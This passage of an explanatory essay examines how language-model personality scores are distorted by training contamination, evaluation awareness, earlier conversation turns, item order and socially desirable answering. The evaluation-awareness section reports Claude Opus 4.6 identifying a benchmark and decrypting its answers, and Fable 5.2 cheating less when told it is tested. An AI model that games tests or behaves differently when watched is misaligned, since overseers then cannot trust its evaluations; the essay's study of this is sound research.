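A personality researcher would learn very little from this check. The item about being reserved is only eight words long, so an exact copy of it could pass. A longer item could also pass if it paraphrased a published one, a weakness that *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* acknowledges in its own use of the method. Personality questionnaires have covered parties, worry and tidiness for decades, so a newly worded item on one of these topics can mean the same thing as an old one.

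New items can serve as a comparison. A researcher could write 20 new items for a trait, keep them off the internet, and check in a sample of people that scores on them agree with scores on the published scale. If a model then gets the same score on both, memorised wording probably has little effect on its answers. The new items are useful only briefly, however. Once the researcher publishes them, they can enter the next round of training data, and if she sends them to a commercial model, the company may keep a record of the conversation. None of the 2026 studies described here compares a model's personality scores on published and unpublished items.

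### Why contamination is not habituation

Contamination complicates comparisons between models much as prior exposure complicates comparisons between animals. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini clearly differ in how well they can recite the Big Five Inventory, so exposure could explain part of any difference in their extraversion scores, just as earlier captivity may explain some of the differences in the great tits' exploration. Exposure can also make scores look stable, because a model that has memorised an answer may give it every time. When researchers set the randomness of a model's output close to zero, as Bhandari and colleagues did, consistent answers are weak evidence of a trait even without memorisation.

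But habituation is a decline in response, and a model does not necessarily respond less to a familiar item. Training makes a model more likely to continue a passage with the words that followed it in the training data. The model's rating may therefore go up if high ratings followed the item and down if low ratings did. If the text contained only the item and its source, the rating may not change at all.

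The usual remedies for habituation don't work either. A goat's reaction to a cone partly recovers after a few weeks without it, but a finished model's internal settings stay the same however long the tester waits. Waiting could make the problem worse if the developer replaces the model in the meantime, because the new version's training data may include more about the test. Presenting a different stimulus just before an item might change the answer, but it would not restore the model to its state before training.

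A closer comparison is a job applicant who has studied the scoring manual for a personality test. The applicant knows what each question measures and could produce almost any profile, but may still answer honestly. An employer who finds the manual in the applicant's bag learns that faking was possible, but needs other evidence, such as the applicant's behavior at work, to tell whether it happened. Han and colleagues' results put researchers in roughly the employer's position. The comparison is imperfect because the applicant has a personality that exists apart from the test, while researchers disagree about whether a language model has one at all.

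### Suspicion of being tested

A model may also treat a conversation as a test even if all the questions are new to it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This differs from contamination, because a newly written questionnaire still looks like a questionnaire, and a model could repeat a memorised answer without any sign that it has identified the test.

A model can both encounter a test's answers and recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. A model may come across answers that have leaked into papers, blog posts and online discussions while it searches, even if they were not in its training data. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Removing leaked answers from the search results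 would have prevented the accidental discoveries but not necessarily the deliberate ones.

The current example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's safety report on the model. In Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, an investigator reviewed each transcript using tools for examining the model's internal activity, and a judge rated the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

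cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because the same 43% could mean that the model behaved much better than it otherwise would, or that it made small changes of no importance. For a personality score, the direction and size of the effect are what matter.

A small experiment with the publicly available version of the model shows how to estimate them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of attempts in which the model took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, compared with a drop from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes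 Fable and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is probably relevant to both.

peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one task. The added line also did more than raise suspicion, since it told the model that its behaviour was being measured, which may have worked as a hint not to cheat. And a model that cheats less when told about a benchmark will not necessarily rate itself as more agreeable on a questionnaire.

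Still, the method would be easy to adapt to language models. A researcher could give a model the same questionnaire many times, each in a new conversation, and randomly add a line saying that it is a personality test. If the scores barely change, knowing about the test may not affect the model's answers, or the model may have recognised the questionnaire without being told, perhaps more so as it saw more questions. To separate these explanations, the researcher could also set ordinary tasks that reveal the same trait, such as replying to an angry customer, with and without the line. If the model is much more patient when told that it is taking a test, its questionnaire score may reflect how it behaves when tested, even if every question is new to it.

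## How earlier turns affect a language model's later answers

A model may become more likely to recognise a personality questionnaire as more of the questions appear in its context. The way the researcher presents the questions determines how many are in the context when the model answers.

One way is to give each item a fresh context, so that a 44-item questionnaire takes 44 separate conversations. *LMLPA* (2024) describes an experiment with GPT-4-Turbo that used this method to stop the questions from affecting one another. Researchers can also put all the items in one prompt and ask for a list of 44 ratings, or ask them in successive turns of a single conversation. These are the things the model has in its context when it rates item 10:

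| | Other items | Its own earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for each item | None | None |
| All items in one prompt | All 43 | Nine |
| Successive turns | The first nine | Nine |

When a model rates several items in response to a single prompt, its earlier ratings become part of the context for later ones, because it writes its reply piece by piece. Comparing this setup with a fresh context for each item therefore changes both whether the context includes the other items and whether it includes the earlier ratings.

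### Matching earlier answers

A language model continues text in a likely way. Someone who has agreed with nine statements about enjoying company will probably agree with a tenth, so a model that has agreed with nine probably will too. When a model picks up a pattern from its context like this, researchers call it in-context learning.

Matching can make a model look as if it has a trait. Suppose a model has no fixed level of extraversion and picks 2 or 4 at random when it meets an item on its own, but copies its first rating when it can see it:

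| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts, first run | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Fresh contexts, second run | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Earlier ratings visible, first run | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier ratings visible, second run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Visible earlier answers can make a model more consistent within a conversation but less consistent between conversations. A researcher who saw only the third row would probably conclude that the model is reliably extraverted, although the next conversation gives the opposite result. The average of four items has a standard deviation of 0.5 from run to run when the ratings are independent, and 1 when three of them copy the first.

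If the first few answers are the same in every run, however, copying them makes the runs more alike. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared fresh contexts with successive turns in seven models, using 120 Big Five items. They gave each model the questionnaire three times while varying one thing, such as the order of the answer options, and counted how many items received the same score all three times. Keeping the earlier answers visible raised this share in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and variation. Here are some of the results, including three of the largest gains and two of the eight declines:

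| Model | What varied | Fresh contexts | Earlier answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wording of the answer options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Order of the answer options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Wording of the items | 28.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Randomness of the output | 40.0% | 24.2% |

More identical answers did not always mean more similar trait scores. For Claude 3.5 Haiku with reworded items, agreement between trait scores fell from 83 to 66 on a scale from 0 to 100. This could happen if the remaining differences in answers between runs were all in the same direction, as in the last two rows of the invented example.

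Sandhan and colleagues tested how strongly models follow their earlier answers by inserting false ones into the conversation. Without this change, the models chose option C, the neutral answer, for only two or three of the 120 items. After the researchers made it appear that the model had answered C every time, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose C for roughly 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all 120.

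Sandhan and colleagues concluded that the GPT models still relied partly on a personality of their own. They may be right, but the experiment shows only that something besides the planted answers affected the models, and the wording of each item could be enough. The experiment also can't show whether the models were repeating the letter C or continuing to act like a person with no strong traits, because C earns 3 points whether or not an item is reverse-scored. Planting an introvert's answers would distinguish these possibilities, because an introvert agrees with some items and disagrees with others.

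Matching earlier answers isn't always an error. When Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters, keeping earlier answers visible raised the share of identical scores from about 35% to about 50%. Accuracy improved much less, with the average error against people's trait scores for the characters falling from 6.9 to 6.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.7 to 6.4 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers gave an error of 8.2.

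### How this differs from an animal that has learned

Answering 120 questions adds text to a language model's context but doesn't change its weights, so deleting the earlier answers from the context immediately removes their effect. A researcher can't similarly erase a goat's memory of a traffic cone before its next test.

Pausing a conversation, even for a month, does not weaken the influence of a model's earlier answers, because the conversation resumes with exactly the same text. Those answers lose their influence only if they drop out of the context or later text outweighs them.

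The researcher can also copy a conversation, which has no equivalent in animal testing. After the fifth question, she can ask about parties in one copy and about worry in another, and neither question affects the other. By asking the same question with and without an earlier turn, she can measure that turn's effect on a single model, not just the average effect on a group.

### Asking the items in a different order

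The order of test items may affect a language model's answers whenever earlier items or answers are visible in its context, but it can't if each item is given in a fresh context.

Sandhan and colleagues kept earlier answers visible and presented the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the five traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had similar trait scores in all three orders. The scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait. This is consistent with the results for planted answers, because grouping gives a model several answers about the same trait to match.

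Yet the two GPT models' trait scores changed most between fresh contexts and successive turns. A model can be robust to item order and still be strongly affected by the conversation, because halfway through a 120-item questionnaire its context contains dozens of earlier answers, whatever order the items came in.

An older paper, *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave fairly steady Big Five scores across 2,500 combinations of instructions, wording, language and answer format. This suggested that order had little effect, but the study shuffled the items throughout and showed 17 to 27 at a time, so it did not test order separately from the other factors.

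Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, tested the effect of question order on a much larger scale. They gave models the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad in 250 random orders. The models answered one item per turn with their earlier answers visible, and the researchers set output randomness to zero so that any differences would come from the order. Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) had standard deviations above 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

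If the model rates an item 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth, the item's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the ratings of the eight extraversion items in the Big Five Inventory each vary this much but independently, the extraversion score has a standard deviation of only about 0.11. Matching could make the ratings rise and fall together, in which case the score's standard deviation would be 0.3. The standard deviation of single items is therefore not enough to determine how unstable the trait scores are.

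To test whether the conversation itself makes answers more variable, Tosato and colleagues asked items either in fresh contexts or in successive turns of one conversation. They used 100 paraphrases of each item because question order has no effect in fresh contexts. When earlier answers were visible, the four largest models answered more consistently, and the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters answered much less consistently. This roughly agrees with *CAPE*, where Llama 3.1 8B was the only model whose answers became less consistent under most variations. Small models probably become less consistent because they follow their earlier answers but lack a steady starting point, so a different first answer changes many later ones.

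The four largest models that Tosato and colleagues tested became more consistent when they could see their own answers, and sensitivity to question order is not unique to machines. The study's results are therefore not enough to support its suggestion that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour.

### A two-question example

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half the respondents heard the question about Clinton first and the other half heard the one about Gore first:

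| | Yes for Clinton | Yes for Gore | Yes for one and no for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton first | 50% | 60% | 22.1% |
| Gore first | 57% | 68% | 22.5% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's when his question came second, but the share of people who gave two different answers hardly changed. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, examines whether the same holds for language models. The equality is:

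P(yes, no) + P(no, yes) with Clinton first = P(yes, no) + P(no, yes) with Gore first

The QQ ("quantum question") equality comes from a theory of judgement that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics. It allows order effects but restricts their form, and it held approximately in 72 sets of human data.

Kang proves that simple copying can also satisfy the equality. Suppose respondents repeat their first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answer the second question as they would have answered it first. The share who trust Gore when asked about him second is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68%, or about 61%, and the share who trust Clinton when asked about him second is 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 50%, or about 57%. Both are very close to the poll results. The two answers differ in 30% of cases in either order, so the equality holds exactly. In the actual poll they differed in about 22% of cases, probably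 because people who trusted one man tended to trust the other. A language model that satisfied the equality could therefore have been matching its earlier answers.

Kang ran the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, with 18 pairs of questions. He placed each possible first answer in the conversation, recorded the probabilities the model gave to the two possible second answers, and then did the same with the questions in reverse order. The equality failed for 13 of the pairs.

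This result shows little about how the model handles order, because for 17 of the 18 pairs most of its probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. If a respondent always answers the same way, its two answers differ either never or every time, so the equality must either hold exactly or fail completely. Swapping the A and B labels on the options also changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that had them. Kang sensibly recommends checking that a model's answers vary enough before comparing them with a survey.

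### Showing more items at once

The best-known effect of presenting items together is that models give more flattering answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a fresh context for every batch. These are the average scores for GPT-4, which was then one of the leading models:

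| | One item at a time | 20 items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the top eighth. Changing the order or wording of the items made little difference.

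Salecha and colleagues think the models worked out that they were taking a personality test. With five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the survey was, even when it saw only one item, had about the same effect as showing it five items. Matching earlier answers can't explain the one-item result, because there were none to match, but it could still have added to the change with 20 items.

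A fresh context may still show that the model is being tested. Tosato and colleagues opened every fresh context by telling the model that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation. Their comparison is a good way to isolate the effect of earlier turns, but their single items are not equivalent to those of Salecha and colleagues, which had no such label.

Newer models can identify which answers are flattering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 personality items 30 times, 25 items at a time and in a new random order each time. Each model's ratings agreed almost perfectly across repetitions.

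O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 to answer four questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle as a random member of the public. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the model gave significantly healthier answers when it saw all the items together than when each item had a fresh context. GPT-4o mini's depression score dropped from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. On the drinking questionnaire, though, the same model reported drinking more when it saw all the items together.

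O'Malley suggests that the models may have recognised a test and given flattering answers, but cautions that a longer prompt could also have made them write in a more clinical style, or that a mixture of positive and negative items could have pulled their answers towards the middle.

Seeing the whole questionnaire may also have helped the models to imagine an ordinary person. In his figures, all 14 of the healthier scores were closer to the published population averages than the scores from fresh contexts were. The average for depression is about 3, so 5.6 is a much more believable score for a random member of the public than 17.5. The comparison is rough because the published averages come from particular countries and samples, but it is a reason not to treat the answers from fresh contexts as true and the others as distorted.

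### Conversations between questionnaires

Earlier turns can affect later answers even when they don't contain a questionnaire. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models' trait scores changed after descriptions of different places and events. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the model Mixtral played a set of fictional characters. As the simulated conversations got longer, the characters' rank order on personal values became less stable.

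More recent work separates how a model rates itself from how it behaves. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, told seven models to play people with strong, moderate or weak signs of ADHD. Each model then talked about a typical workday for 18 turns with a partner that asked simple, neutral questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item ADHD scale, and three other language models rated it from the conversation so far. The scores run from 0 to 36:

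| | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs, self-rating | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong signs, observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs, self-rating | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate signs, observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The self-ratings alone showed no change, but they are weak evidence that the model continued to act the part. The instructions describing the character were still available to the model each time, so it could rate itself correctly by reading them again. If its ratings from turn 6 also stayed in the context, it could have repeated those.

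The observers' ratings are more informative, and they compared well with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 texts. Since the observers read everything up to that point, the later turns may have been milder than the table suggests. If their ratings were averages of what they read, the last six turns alone would have scored only about 11 for a character with strong signs. However, the conversation may have moved on to subjects where ADHD is less noticeable, or the observers may judge long texts differently from short ones. The decline ranged from 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

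Self-ratings can also change over a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had five models play patients from published case reports in conversations of nine exchanges. The models completed an eating disorder questionnaire, scored from 0 to 6, after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges. Scores rose in four models, by amounts ranging from 0.08 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) to 0.22 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). GPT OSS 120B's score fell by 0.09, which could be chance.

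These changes are small, but they moved the models' scores further from those of real patients. In an experiment without a long conversation, the models had already scored 0.7 to 1.8 points too high on average. Most of the rise was in items about restricting food. Scores on items about weight and body shape were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

The conversation partner was neutral, but every conversation was about eating. Talking about food and illness for nine exchanges may have brought more symptoms into the context, or completing the questionnaire twice may have affected the answers the third time. Haase and colleagues could separate these explanations by copying each conversation and giving some copies the questionnaire only after the ninth exchange. A conversation of the same length about gardening would help to show whether the topic mattered.

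### Fresh contexts as untested animals

A fresh context shows how the model answers when no earlier question has affected it. It has much the same purpose as the goats that met their first object on the day of the others' second test. In one respect it is a better control, because those goats were different animals from the ones already tested, whereas the same model can answer in both conditions and doesn't age between them.

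Starting each conversation in a fresh context makes thorough designs practical for language models, while few people who work with goats could run anything similar. A 44-item questionnaire has 1,892 ordered pairs of items. Running each pair 20 times, to see how the first item affects the second, would take about 38,000 short conversations, roughly as many model calls as Haase and colleagues made in their whole study. For longer sequences, a researcher could use a Williams design with 44 orders and repeat it as often as she liked.

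Starting a new conversation doesn't remove what the model learned about the questionnaire in training, so the model resembles a goat that has never been in the test pen but may have grown up around the test object. Any instructions that a company adds to every conversation also remain. If the company replaces the model during the study, the change resembles a period effect, which the researcher can avoid by using a fixed version.

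The greater danger is treating repeated fresh runs as retests. In the patient study, 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced exactly the same score in all 50 runs. But all the runs sampled the same model in the same state, which is more like timing one video of a goat 50 times than testing the goat in 50 different weeks. Between real tests a goat eats, grows, fights and learns, and a stable temperament persists through these changes.

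Repeated samples are still useful for measuring how much chance affects a score. *PTCBENCH* found little variation over five separate runs under neutral conditions, while *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that scores were volatile and strongly affected by changes in the input. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can score consistently on repeats of the same prompt and still be sensitive to changes in it.

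Nor does a small spread across runs mean high repeatability, which depends on differences between individuals. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives averages over 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory, with the standard deviations in brackets:

| | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) |
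| GPT-5 | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) |
| People | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) |

The figures for people describe how much different people vary, while those for the models describe how much one model varies between runs, so comparing them does not show that the models are more consistent than people. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If each model counts as an individual, repeatability across these runs is about 0.65 for extraversion. For agreeableness it is effectively zero, because the three models have almost the same average. Three models are far too few for a proper estimate, but the example shows that every model can give nearly the same score each time without the scores distinguishing one model from another.

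A new conversation can also contain information from earlier ones, because some chat products save notes about a user or search past conversations and add what they find to the context. If a researcher gives a model the questionnaire on Monday and again on Tuesday, the model could have a summary of Monday's answers in its context on Tuesday. Haase and colleagues avoided this by making every run a separate call that shared nothing with the others. Anyone who uses an ordinary chat product should turn its memory off and check that this worked, for example by mentioning an invented name in one conversation and asking for it in the next. If the model gives the name, information has carried over, but a failure to give it doesn't rule this out, because the product may have saved other details, such as the user's interest in personality tests.
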